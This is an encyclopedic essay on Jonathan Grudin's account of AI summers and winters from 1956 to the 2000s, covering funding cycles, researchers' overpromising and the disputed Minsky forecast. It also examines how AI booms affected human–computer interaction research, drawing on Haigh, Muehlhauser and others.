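# Jonathan Grudin on AI summers, AI winters and overpromising

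## The summers and winters Grudin counts, from 1956 to the 2000s

Jonathan Grudin (born 1949) is an American researcher in human–computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. He worked at Microsoft from 1998 to 2022 and is an affiliate professor at the University of Washington. Since the mid-2000s he has described the history of artificial intelligence (AI) as a repeating cycle of summers and winters. In an AI summer, funding and public optimism are high. In an AI winter, sponsors withhold money because earlier promises about AI did not come true. Grudin trained as a cognitive psychologist and then worked for years as the HCI person in groups that worked on AI, including one at MCC, a consortium that American companies founded in 1982 in response to a Japanese computing programme. He was puzzled that the two fields had so little to do with each other, and this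 led him to write the history.

Grudin sketched this account in a 2006 magazine essay, "Turing Maturing". Nova (2006), in *About AI and HCI*, highlighted the passage on funding, where Grudin wrote that AI looked to future possibilities and relied heavily on governments, while industry paid for research on products in or near wide use. The fullest version is Grudin's *AI and HCI* (2009), an article in AI Magazine. Grudin retold it with more figures in a handbook chapter, *A Moving Target* (2012), and a book, *From Tool to Partner*, followed in 2017. Grudin and Jacques (2019) moved on to chatbots in *Chatbots, Humbots, and the Quest for Artificial General Intelligence*, and Grudin (2023) added large language models in *ChatGPT and Chat History*. When Grudin compares HCI with AI, he mostly uses "HCI" to mean CHI, the branch of HCI centred on computer science and on the CHI conference of the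 Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists.

Grudin calls the 2009 article a social history, and writes that history is more about adopting a perspective than about being right or wrong. In 2012 he acknowledged that a historian can get details wrong, but wrote that no history is ever finally right. Some of his details need correcting, and one of them affects the order of events.

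### How the cycle turns

Grudin identifies AI summers and winters by two measures, the funding climate and public perception. He supports them with budgets, attendance figures and quotations but does not combine these into an index, so where each season begins and ends is a matter of judgement. Each cycle has four stages: researchers predict that machines will soon match people, sponsors fund the attempt, the machines fall short, and the sponsors cut back until something revives their interest.

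This depends on a few sponsors mattering a great deal, as they did in early AI, when only governments could afford the computers. In 2023 Grudin recalled giving the former chief architect of the TX-2, a giant MIT computer of the late 1950s, his estimate of its cost. The architect replied that nobody had kept accounts: "Give me any number, and I'll agree to it." Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing who disputes part of Grudin's chronology, gives much the same diagnosis in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). He argues that AI was vulnerable because a handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, on expensive computers, and for decades produced little with the commercial potential to attract other backers.

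The table gives the episodes as Grudin tells them, with the year in which he counts each sum's dollars.

| Season | What set it off | Money | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First enthusiasm, 1956 to about 1960 | Forecasts by participants in the Dartmouth workshop | No figure | Unimpressive early programs; a brief dip |
| Summer, 1960s to early 1970s | US response to Sputnik; ARPA's computing office, 1962 | Project MAC: $14 million for 1963, over $20 million a year by the late 1960s (2009 dollars) | Lighthill Report, 1973; end of ARPA's speech programme, 1975 |
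| Winter, mid-1970s to early 1980s | Disappointed sponsors in Britain and the US | British funding almost gone; no US figure | Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1981–82 |
| Summer, 1980s | Fifth Generation project and Western replies | Strategic Computing: $400 million in 1988 (2009 dollars). ESPRIT and Alvey: over $200 million a year from 1984 (2012 dollars) | Strategic Computing's promised systems did not arrive |
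| Winter, 1990s | DARPA's cuts, after $2 billion of spending (2009 dollars) | Scarce grants; less support for graduate students | A gradual thaw from the late 1990s |

### From Dartmouth to the Lighthill Report

The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in 1955, in the mathematician John McCarthy's call for a workshop at Dartmouth College the next summer. The participants' forecasts attracted much attention. By 1960, in the words of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the first reasoning and translation programs had "taken the bloom off the rose". Grudin compares this to a passing cold front, but he offers little evidence even for a setback that small. He reports no budget cuts. He cites only Moravec's remark and the fact that managers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were looking for new uses for the TX-2 computer, on which a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, then built a pioneering graphics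 program.

Grudin credits the recovery to the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite, which he dates to 1958, though it took place in October 1957. The launch cannot by itself have ended a slump that set in around 1960, so its effect must have been slower. The US government founded the defence research agency ARPA in 1958 in response to Sputnik, and in 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider became director of ARPA's new Information Processing Techniques Office. From there AI received what Grudin calls extraordinary support.

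Grudin's main example is Project MAC at MIT, but his figures for its budget differ between versions. In 2012 he wrote that it started at $13 million a year and reached $24 million in 1969, in 2012 dollars. His earlier article gave the starting figure as $14 million, which should have become about $15 million because US prices rose by about 7% between 2009 and 2012. The discrepancy is small, and both versions show strong growth. A bigger problem is that Project MAC also developed time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, so its budget overstates what AI received.

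According to Haigh, ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review or any commitment to specific results. In 1971 it began large programmes in speech recognition and language understanding, but it ended the speech programme in 1975, disappointed with the progress. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 to the Science Research Council, which funded university science, and was generally negative about AI's chances of scaling up to real-world problems. The British government then stopped almost all AI funding. Grudin says the resulting winter lasted nearly a decade.

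### Japan, DARPA and the collapse of the late 1980s

Japan presented its plans for a new generation of computers at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and in 1982 its government set up an institute to run a ten-year Fifth Generation project focused on AI. The United States and Europe responded quickly. The US Congress relaxed antitrust law so that about 20 companies could found MCC. Britain launched the Alvey programme and Europe launched ESPRIT. DARPA, as ARPA was now called, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.

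In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Haigh credits Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford with much of the American alarm. Feigenbaum was the leading advocate of expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers got by interviewing human specialists. He warned that Japan would overtake the US in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested on the scale of the space shuttle. He also co-founded three companies in the field.

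Strategic Computing's researchers promised a land vehicle that would drive itself, a "pilot's associate" and a battlefield management system. By the end of the decade DARPA had none of them, although Haigh reports that speech recognition progressed well. DARPA's disappointment contributed to the cuts, but Haigh reports that Reagan-era budget cuts also reduced the effort and that DARPA's leaders redirected computer research towards high-performance numerical computing. DARPA gave up the vehicle at the end of 1987, but it had funded work at Carnegie Mellon University that later developments in self-driving built on.

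Companies were also funding AI by then. Grudin cites an estimate that 150 US companies invested about $2 billion in it in 1985. He gives the same figure in both versions, but the 2009 version has no base year and the later chapter generally converts amounts to 2012 dollars, so the exact value is uncertain. Taken at face value, the figure means private firms spent about as much on AI in one year as DARPA spent on Strategic Computing in total. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 article, where Grudin describes government as the single revenue source for 55 years.

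The commercial bust had its own causes, which Grudin mentions but does not build into his cycle. In 1985 the market analysts Ovum expected sales of speech and language products to reach $750 million by 1990, but sales in 1991 were under $90 million (in 2012 dollars, by the 2012 chapter's convention). Makers of LISP machines, expensive workstations designed for the programming language AI researchers favoured, lost their advantage once cheaper computers ran the language nearly as well. Companies that bought expert systems to save on experts found that they had to hire new experts to maintain them. The showpiece expert system, XCON, turned orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into manufacturing plans and, with a related system, saved the company a claimed $40 million a year. By 1989, Haigh notes, Digital needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, a number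 few firms could sustain.

The name "AI winter" dates from the height of this boom. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" and described a worst case in which Strategic Computing would collapse, the Japanese government would get out of computing, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

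According to Grudin, attendance at the AAAI conference peaked at 4,000 to 5,000 between 1986 and 1988, fell below 3,000 in 1990 and below 2,000 in 1991, and then declined gradually to just under 1,000 in 2009. The steep fall is good evidence of a bust, though some of it must reflect the departure of people who came to buy and sell, since the meeting had already begun to feel like a trade show in 1984. The gradual decline after 1991 is weaker evidence, because researchers who stopped attending AAAI had not necessarily left AI. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Haigh finds that combined attendance at AI conferences reached its low point around 1999 and had fully recovered by the early 2010s. By then researchers had spread over about a dozen meetings on robots, vision, neural networks and other specialities.

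### Whether the 1970s had a winter

If the phrase "AI winter" was first used in print or in public in 1984, later writers applied it to the 1970s in retrospect. Haigh thinks they were mistaken. He measured the field by the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI. In 1973, the year of the Lighthill Report, SIGART had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst five years, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977. Haigh also looked at how often English-language books used the phrase "artificial intelligence". Its use stalled in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age, and rose steadily through the 1970s.

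These figures measure people and attention. Joining a special interest group costs little, and a field can gain members while its best-funded laboratories lose grants. Haigh acknowledges that any slowdown at DARPA would have hurt a few elite sites most, and that people from those sites gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Grudin says that the US scaled AI back "sharply" but gives no dollar figure. Neither offers a yearly series of AI funding for the 1970s, which would settle the matter.

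Haigh's argument about causes is more awkward for Grudin, because a winter in Grudin's sense requires that sponsors left *because* promises failed. Haigh writes that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify ending funding for one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but opposed trying to join them in a general science of machine intelligence. In the US, Vietnam-era concern about the military's power over universities led Congress to pass a law in 1973 that barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use. Under that law, an AI laboratory could lose ARPA money even if its programs worked well. The politics of defence research therefore explains some of the American retreat, though disappointment also played a part,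 since ARPA stopped funding the speech programme after judging its results.

Grudin's 2009 article leaves out a bust in machine translation. In 1966 a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA issued a damning report on the field, and American funding for it dried up. The sequence fits his four stages closely, but it falls in the middle of his 1960s summer. AI's sponsors could evidently lose patience with one line of work while spending more on others.

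So the evidence supports a 1970s winter, but a more limited one than Grudin describes. British government funding for AI collapsed, and ARPA money became harder to get and covered a narrower range of work, which affected the few American laboratories that had depended on it. AI as a discipline kept growing. There is much less evidence for the dip of 1960, and without budget figures it is hard to count it as a winter at all.

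### When the last winter ended

The collapse of the late 1980s is much more widely accepted as an AI winter. Haigh calls it the real AI winter. Ted Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, treats the expert-systems boom and the winter after it as an established case, and notes that such busts damage research funding as well as commercial investment. But Haigh points out that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the winter Grudin describes may have been largely American and British.

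Writers agree far less about when the second winter ended. Grudin dates the start of the recovery to the late 1990s, with the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion in 1997 as a possible turning point. Haigh quotes Wikipedia's dates for the winter as 1987 to 1993, but his own dates have changed. In 2024 he wrote of a two-decade slump, and in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) he wrote of a winter that ran through the 1990s and early 2000s. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) gathered 16 diagrams of AI's history from papers, blogs and talks and put them on one scale, from −10 at each diagram's lowest point to +10 at its highest. The diagrams generally show 1995 to 2010 as winter, a period that begins two years after the winter ends by Wikipedia's dates.

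The 16 diagrams are weak evidence about the period. Each diagram's lowest point is scored −10, however mild the downturn, so the scale cannot show how deep a winter was. People who draw such charts also tend to know the earlier ones, so the diagrams may not be independent. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen do not take them as proof that research stood still. They point to a boom between 2000 and 2010 that appears in none of the diagrams, in research on the Semantic Web, a project to make web pages readable by reasoning software. They also give a different cause for the 1970s winter, a 1969 critique of neural networks by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

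Much of the disagreement comes from what each writer measures. Moravec, whom Grudin quotes, judged by intellectual progress and extended the winter back through the well-funded 1980s, because he thought the workstations of the time were far too weak for serious AI. Grudin replies that by most measures the 1980s were great years. In the 1990s, by contrast, grants were scarce, but Haigh lists much lasting work from the period. Judea Pearl's methods for reasoning with probabilities, set out in a 1988 book, spread through the field within a few years. By about 1992, statistical methods, which learn from large collections of text, had displaced hand-written rules in language processing. By the end of the decade, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. In 1996, a neural network from Bell Labs that read handwritten digits went into commercial cheque-reading machines.

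Little of this helped AI's reputation, because much of it wasn't called AI. IBM did not think of its speech research as AI. Neural-network researchers, whom the leading AI departments had long excluded, called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. Haigh attributes their choice of names partly to the stigma the winter had left on the term "AI".

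## Why Grudin thinks AI researchers keep overpromising

In Grudin's account, AI researchers made promises so large that sponsors left when the promises failed, and he quotes many of them. The boldest are about ultraintelligence, machine intelligence far beyond human ability. The word comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Grudin treats it as an earlier name for the singularity or artificial general intelligence (AGI). These are the main forecasts he collects from before 2000.

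| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1949 | Computers could enter any field of human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms" | None |
| Allen Newell and Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer would be world chess champion, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs | 1967 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines would be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
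| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | A machine would have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–78 |
| Douglas Lenat | 1984 | CYC, a project at MCC, would achieve machine self-education | 1994 |
| Ray Kurzweil; Hans Moravec | 1999 | Ultraintelligence would arrive in 30 to 40 years | 2029–39 |

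Turing gave no date, and the deadlines set in 1999 have not yet passed. The chess forecast came true 30 years late.

For the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources and found some of them milder in context. Simon, for instance, added that people would keep a comparative advantage in work that involved rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service. This softens his forecast about jobs more than his forecast about machines, since comparative advantage can leave people with work even when machines can do all of it. Good kept moving his date. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years.

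### The Minsky quotation

The most extreme forecast in the table comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In it, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting human-level intelligence "in from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level within months. Grudin quoted this in 2009 and again in 2023, without mentioning that Minsky denied having said it.

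Minsky's denial is well documented. Muehlhauser cites two historians of AI, one of whom reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time. He also cites a later interview in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Minsky also recalled sharing John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981.

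Darrach was a careless reporter. He called Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey. He described following the robot down a corridor and watching it push a block off a platform. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team had been changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything.

Even so, Minsky did make bold statements. The journalist John Horgan recalls in *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)* that, before he interviewed Minsky, a former associate warned him of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". In 1967 Minsky also wrote, under his own name, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That quotation suits Grudin's purpose better than the magazine's because it shows real overconfidence, though it sets a deadline of decades rather than a few years.

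### What the founders took intelligence to be

Across several papers, Grudin attributes the forecasts to the founders' training, the price of early computers, the Cold War, the field's repeated return under new names, and the press.

Turing, McCarthy, Minsky and Good all began as mathematicians. Much of mathematics follows from a few axioms and rules, and early AI researchers chose similar problems, such as proving theorems and playing chess or checkers. Good thought a program that could play chess with the back-row pieces shuffled would be a first step towards ultraintelligence. Grudin argues that if intelligence consists of applying exact rules to a small set of symbols, a tireless computer is already almost intelligent. But people deal with ambiguity all their lives, while to a logician it suggests an error. McCarthy wrote that the aim had been "to get away from studying human behavior".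 Grudin thinks this neglect of psychology led the founders to underestimate how complex intelligence is, and therefore to overestimate their chances of building it.

A 1983 book co-written by the expert-systems advocate Edward Feigenbaum, which Muehlhauser quotes, independently supports this. According to the book, young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that the essence of great chess playing was the core of human intellect.

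But the founders' training is a poor predictor of who overpromised. McCarthy named Newell and Simon as the only early participants who studied human behaviour, and they made two of the boldest dated forecasts in the table. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, took part in the Dartmouth workshop and wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Grudin partly anticipates this objection by saying that faith in rationality was widespread in the 1960s. His example is Robert McNamara's "whiz kids", who brought computers and statistics to the Pentagon in 1961. That is plausible, but then the cause is an intellectual fashion that mathematicians shared with many others.

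Allen (1998), in *AI Growing Up*, attributes the misjudgments to the field's youth. He writes that people are overawed by a machine that plays excellent chess but might be unimpressed by one that understands language, although language is the harder problem. Researchers can be just as wrong about what is difficult. If youth was the cause, forecasts should have become more cautious as the field aged, and for a time they did. Muehlhauser found only three published predictions of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992.

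### Negroponte's argument about context

Grudin most closely analyzes an argument by Nicholas Negroponte, who led a research group at MIT and published *The Architecture Machine* in 1970. Grudin accepts Negroponte's premise that any rule or design procedure becomes risky when someone applies it without regard to context. From this premise, Negroponte concluded that a machine must itself "recognize and understand the context before carrying out an operation".

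From that conclusion, Negroponte reasoned that the machine would have to be intelligent to notice when a change of context had changed the meaning of something. It would therefore need sensors and effectors to deal with the real world. It would also have to hold a conversation, which meant understanding natural language, gestures, smiles and frowns, and building a model of how its human partner talked. His worry about misapplied rules had led him to a research programme for a machine with most human abilities.

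Grudin calls the conclusion about context a false inference. Somebody has to understand the context, but it can be the person using the machine. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, who later worked at ARPA, had described a partnership of this kind, in which people set the goals and judged the results while computers did the routine work.

Grudin is right about the logic, but his alternative assumes that a person is there to supervise, and some sponsors wanted machines that could act alone. The self-driving vehicle that DARPA later paid for had no driver, so it had to interpret the road itself. Negroponte's requirement holds for a project like that.

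### Price, fear, new names and the press

Grudin uses the TX-2, an MIT computer whose costs nobody tracked, to explain why early researchers aimed so high. It weighed over a ton and was far less capable than a smartwatch. He writes that an intelligent watch would not have justified spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but human-level intelligence did. By his account, all AI researchers therefore shared the goal of building a machine equal to humans for the field's first 25 years. As computers became cheaper, researchers could pursue narrower goals. Those who kept the original goal adopted the term AGI in the early 2000s to set themselves apart.

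The story explains why AI depended on governments better than it explains why researchers promised so much. Grudin himself wrote in 2012 that the military funded the early machines without considering cost and judged them only on technical success. If so, researchers would not have needed forecasts to justify the expense. ARPA also paid for time-sharing and computer networks, which did not depend on human-level AI. Licklider was not convinced that intelligent machines were close. He cited an Air Force estimate of 20 years, but wrote that the period in which people and computers worked as partners might last 10 years or 500.

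Grudin's third reason is fear. The world had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, political leaders seemed unable to end the Cold War, and AI seemed to offer a way out. Grudin read the Life article as a student in 1970 and found it reassuring. In it, Darrach reported that AI researchers thought intelligent machines could "wipe out war and poverty", and also quoted Minsky as saying that the Russians were only about three years behind. Sponsors also feared foreign rivals, first after Sputnik and later because of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Fear helps to explain why governments listened, but it is less useful for explaining why researchers made the forecasts, since Kurzweil and Moravec made theirs after the Cold War had ended.

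According to Grudin, the field came back under other names after a failure. In the 1980s researchers used "AI" sparingly and preferred "expert systems", "knowledge engineering" or "machine learning". Senator describes the same habit after the expert-systems bust, when funding proposals used terms like "machine intelligence" or "decision support". Thomas Haigh wrote in Communications of the ACM that "artificial intelligence" was itself a brand invented to win funding for the Dartmouth workshop.

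Grudin compares the new names to new bottles for wine that was partly old, but much of the change was real. Researchers had moved from general problem-solving to programs for one specialised domain, and Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about such programs and their commercial use. Lenat's forecast for CYC was unusual for its time. The shift to specialised programs weakens the link between overpromising and the founders' idea of intelligence, because researchers still promised too much after lowering their aims. The 1980s bust followed promises about military vehicles and business software.

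Grudin's last reason is that the mainstream press finds utopian and dystopian forecasts irresistible. In 2009 a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found almost unanimous agreement that ultraintelligence was not on the horizon, and the media, he says, hyped "the singularity" anyway. In the Life article, for example, Darrach mentioned computer scientists who thought talk of machine autonomy was "cybernetic hoopla", but dismissed most of them as engineers preoccupied with hardware. Grudin took his most striking quotation from the same article, though, and the more the press exaggerated, the less reliable its quotations are as evidence of what researchers promised.

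### Why exaggeration can pay

Some prominent AI researchers have defended exaggerated forecasts by saying they attract and motivate students and bring in funding. Grudin allows that they may be right, but he thinks the forecasts also do harm. Researchers in neighbouring fields may see them as intellectually inelegant and as unfair competition for resources. Sponsors may eventually withdraw their support. Real achievements look insignificant beside the promise of a genius computer that will solve the world's problems. Grudin thinks this contributes to the field's old complaint that people stop calling a technique AI once it works.

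Lieberman (2009), in *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, calls this "disappearing AI". Reading printed text was the subject of multimillion-dollar ARPA projects in the 1960s and 1970s, but by 2009 a $100 scanner came with software that did it well. Descendants of expert systems approved credit card purchases. Lieberman argues that each success becomes part of the field that uses it, so people think of a search engine as information retrieval and a robot vacuum cleaner as a household appliance. This explanation, which has little to do with hype, fits his examples better than Grudin's does, since the scanner software would have become an ordinary office product whatever anyone had said in 1970.

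It is hard to establish whether exaggeration brings in money, and Grudin gives no figures. But some researchers did report feeling pressure to exaggerate. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that when AI funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Winston worried that a new fad would end in disappointment too.

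His remark suggests a simpler reason for overpromising than most of Grudin's. A laboratory that makes a bold forecast may get a grant now, while the whole field shares the loss of trust later. If it stays modest, it alone is worse off, and the field's reputation barely changes. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), which advises language-technology researchers on how to talk to journalists, makes part of this argument. Wilson writes that realistic expectations do the community little harm compared with a sudden collapse of interest, but that one careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees the field. Such incentives would persist from one generation of researchers to the next and apply to narrow products as much as to human-level AI, so they explain the overpromising of the 1980s better than the founders' mathematical training does.

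### Other explanations for the failures

Moravec blamed weak computers, and early machines were certainly far slower than today's. In 1961 Minsky said an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Moravec's explanation is compatible with Grudin's, since anyone who thinks intelligence consists of a few rules will also think a small computer can hold it. But if Moravec is right, the forecasters' main mistake was about timing, and better hardware would eventually correct it.

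In *A Brief History of AI*, Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) doubt that better hardware alone would have been enough. Early researchers assumed that with faster machines and more memory, programs that solved toy problems would also solve real ones. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, later showed that many of the real problems were intractable. The search methods of the 1960s would therefore have run into trouble even on much better computers, although this argument may not apply to programs that learn from data.

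In 2008, the American computer scientist James Hendler published an account of the 1980s AI winter in which promises made that decade play little part. As Wilson summarises it, US government cuts in the 1970s took five to ten years to have an effect because projects that were already approved ran to completion. AI researchers then "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress. Meanwhile, cheap hardware disrupted the established order in research.

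The delayed effect of the cuts is hard to reconcile with American spending on AI, which rose steeply between 1983 and 1988, when much of that effect should have appeared. Hendler's account also involves overpromising at an earlier stage, because he explains the cuts by quoting James Lighthill's 1973 judgment that AI's discoveries had nowhere produced the major impact "that was then promised". But Lighthill was writing for a British research council, so the quotation is weak evidence about American motives. Grudin's explanation leaves out Hendler's stronger point, about expert systems, that a field can damage its standing by giving up credit for what works as well as by claiming too much.

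Defence policy also changed. In addition to the 1973 law on military uses, DARPA began to ask for specific timelines and deliverables, according to Toosi and colleagues. This may have encouraged overpromising, because applicants who have to name a product and a date make a specific promise that they may fail to keep. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which promised three military systems, fits that description. These histories do not show that applicants changed their claims in response, so the link is a conjecture.

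Menzies (2003) writes in *21st-Century AI* that new technologies typically go through inflated expectations and then disappointment, so he sees nothing peculiar to AI in this pattern. He compares the AI boom of the 1980s with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, which happened without logicians misleading investors. The comparison explains a single boom and bust well, but it is less clear why one field should go through several, unless each wave counts as a new technology.

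### How far the quotations can be trusted

Grudin chose the forecasts he discusses knowing how they had turned out. Most early AI publications contained no forecast of how quickly human-level AI would come, according to Muehlhauser, and sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about it. In a public discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky both argued for optimism, but John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied that he was "not at all converted".

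The earliest known survey of experts dates from 1972, before the British cuts. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. This is hard to reconcile with Grudin's statement in 2023 that leading AI researchers in 1960 agreed on 1980 as the date for ultraintelligence. He cites the Life interviews as evidence, but these took place in 1970, and the article is unreliable.

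Still, the people he quotes were prominent. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy founded the three leading American laboratories, and Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Their views could influence sponsors even if most of their colleagues disagreed. The quotations are therefore reasonable evidence of what the field's leaders thought, but poor evidence of opinion across the field.

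Sceptics also made mistakes. Grudin notes that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who identified exaggerated AI predictions in a 1972 book, also dismissed the potential of computer chess, and that on this point "his crystal ball proved no better" than Newell and Simon's. Grudin says the quality of Deep Blue's middle game surprised Dreyfus. Muehlhauser judged that Dreyfus's 1965 report was largely correct in its criticism of the AI methods of the time, and for roughly the right reasons.

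## What the cycle did to human–computer interaction research

Grudin argues that AI's booms held back HCI because the two fields competed for money, people and attention. In 2009 he wrote, "When AI was ascendant, HCI languished; during AI 'winters,' HCI thrived." In the article's abstract, he makes the milder claim that HCI moved more slowly when AI was in favour.

Grudin's claim is that AI and human–computer interaction competed for funding and took turns growing. Two fields can compete for the same grants and still grow together if total funding rises every year. Grudin has good evidence that the fields competed, but much less that they took turns.

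### Different sponsors, machines and users

Grudin traces the rivalry to differences between AI and CHI, the branch of HCI he mostly writes about.

| | AI | CHI |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Distant goals; slow progress tolerated | Products close to widespread use |
| Machines | Mainframes, later costly workstations | Computers cheap enough for a mass market |
| Main sponsors | Governments | Companies |
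| Typical users | Trained staff whose jobs required the system | People who chose to use it |

The last row covers what Grudin calls discretionary use. A data-entry clerk in 1970 used a computer because the job required it, and the employer could train the clerk to cope with an awkward system. Most programmers used computers because they enjoyed it, and they were the first large group of discretionary users. Home computers and PCs later added millions more, who could give up on a program they disliked.

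The two kinds of use required different research. In the 1980s the US and British governments paid for studies of speech and expert systems. Researchers in these studies typically trained people, ran controlled experiments and looked for small but statistically significant effects. CHI researchers usually watched a few newcomers try a product and looked for major problems.

These differences explain why the fields seldom worked together, but they make competition for money harder to understand. If DARPA funded AI and computer companies funded CHI, a cut in DARPA's AI budget freed no money for CHI. The fields could compete only where they drew on the same resources, such as a scarce computer, a company laboratory, a grant programme or a university department with a post to fill.

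### Why work on screens could look pointless

AI's forecasts could also hurt HCI without affecting its funding. In the 1960s HCI researchers worked on screen layouts, command names and text editors. Anyone who expected human-level machines within a few years could assume that the machines would solve such problems. In the 1980s AI researchers and the press regularly announced that people would soon communicate with computers mainly by speech and ordinary language. Grudin writes that this implied HCI research on other kinds of interaction was "largely pointless". Such predictions could discourage students from choosing HCI.

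J. C. R. Licklider had answered this argument in 1960, in a passage that Farooq and Grudin (2016) quote at length in *Human-Computer Integration*. He avoided a quarrel with AI enthusiasts by conceding that machines would eventually dominate thinking. But he argued that even if such machines arrived within 20 years, as the Air Force estimated, a partnership between people and computers that took five years to develop would still be useful for 15. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, and he expected those years to be the most creative in intellectual history.

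Licklider's case for HCI did not depend on who was right about when AI would arrive. Even ten years of better work could justify five years of research, and any delay in AI would increase the benefit. His list of things to develop included desk and wall displays as well as automatic speech recognition, so he did not treat screens and conversation as alternatives.

### Where the fields competed

The earliest case concerns computer time. When MIT's managers wanted new uses for the TX-2 computer, Ivan Sutherland built Sketchpad, a program that let people create, copy and move objects on a screen. Grudin credits it with the first graphical user interface (GUI), in which people work with pictures instead of typed commands. He says HCI thrived here on resources that AI's decline had freed. Sketchpad shows what people could achieve with access to a rare machine, but there is little evidence that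 AI lost funding in 1960, so the spare hours may have had nothing to do with AI's reputation.

During the AI winter of the 1970s, influential HCI laboratories formed at Xerox PARC, IBM, Digital, Bell Labs, Britain's Applied Psychology Unit and the University of California San Diego. Grudin writes that it was "not coincidental that HCI waxed as AI waned", but he doesn't trace any money or staff from one field to the other. Four of the six laboratories belonged to companies, whose budgets did not depend on ARPA's AI programmes. Xerox had founded PARC in 1970, before the winter began. Many of the psychologists who moved into HCI had a more immediate reason, since academic jobs in psychology had become scarce.

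The best evidence of competition comes from MCC, the American research consortium where Grudin worked in the 1980s. MCC turned down some HCI proposals because they did not promise to raise productivity tenfold. A clearer menu would not have met that standard, but the self-educating machine promised by MCC's CYC project easily would have. In this case, overpromising in AI may have directly harmed HCI by raising the benefit that a proposal had to offer.

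But MCC also hired many HCI researchers, including Grudin, for projects that included AI work. A large group under Jim Hollan built tools for designing interfaces. MCC later disbanded this programme, which Grudin cites as one reason fewer AI papers appeared at CHI in the 1990s. AI funding had supported HCI jobs shaped by AI's priorities, and some of those jobs disappeared when the AI summer ended.

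Attention also shifted toward AI. In 1985 Brian Gaines, editor of the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*, published a history of HCI that ended with the response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The journal then concentrated so heavily on AI that in 1989 it produced an offshoot, *Knowledge Acquisition*. The two merged again in 1996, well into the next winter, under a title that referred to human–computer studies. This fits Grudin's pattern closely, but HCI authors still had outlets in the meantime. The CHI conference was already running, and a new journal, *Human–Computer Interaction*, had started in 1985.

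### Cases that fit badly

In the 1990s, many computer science departments added HCI to their core courses and hired HCI faculty, while support for AI graduate students fell. This is Grudin's main evidence that HCI thrived during that AI winter, though he gives no numbers.

His account of the National Science Foundation (NSF) in the same years suggests the opposite. When DARPA cut its support, AI researchers looked for money elsewhere, and Grudin reports that much of the budget of NSF's Human Interaction Program went to AI topics. In the early 1990s, a programme manager told Grudin he was proudest of having doubled the already sizable funding for natural language understanding. Researchers in distributed AI, whom DARPA had dropped, quietly persuaded another manager to give them a significant part of the budget for collaboration systems, and NSF's associate director was dismayed to find out.

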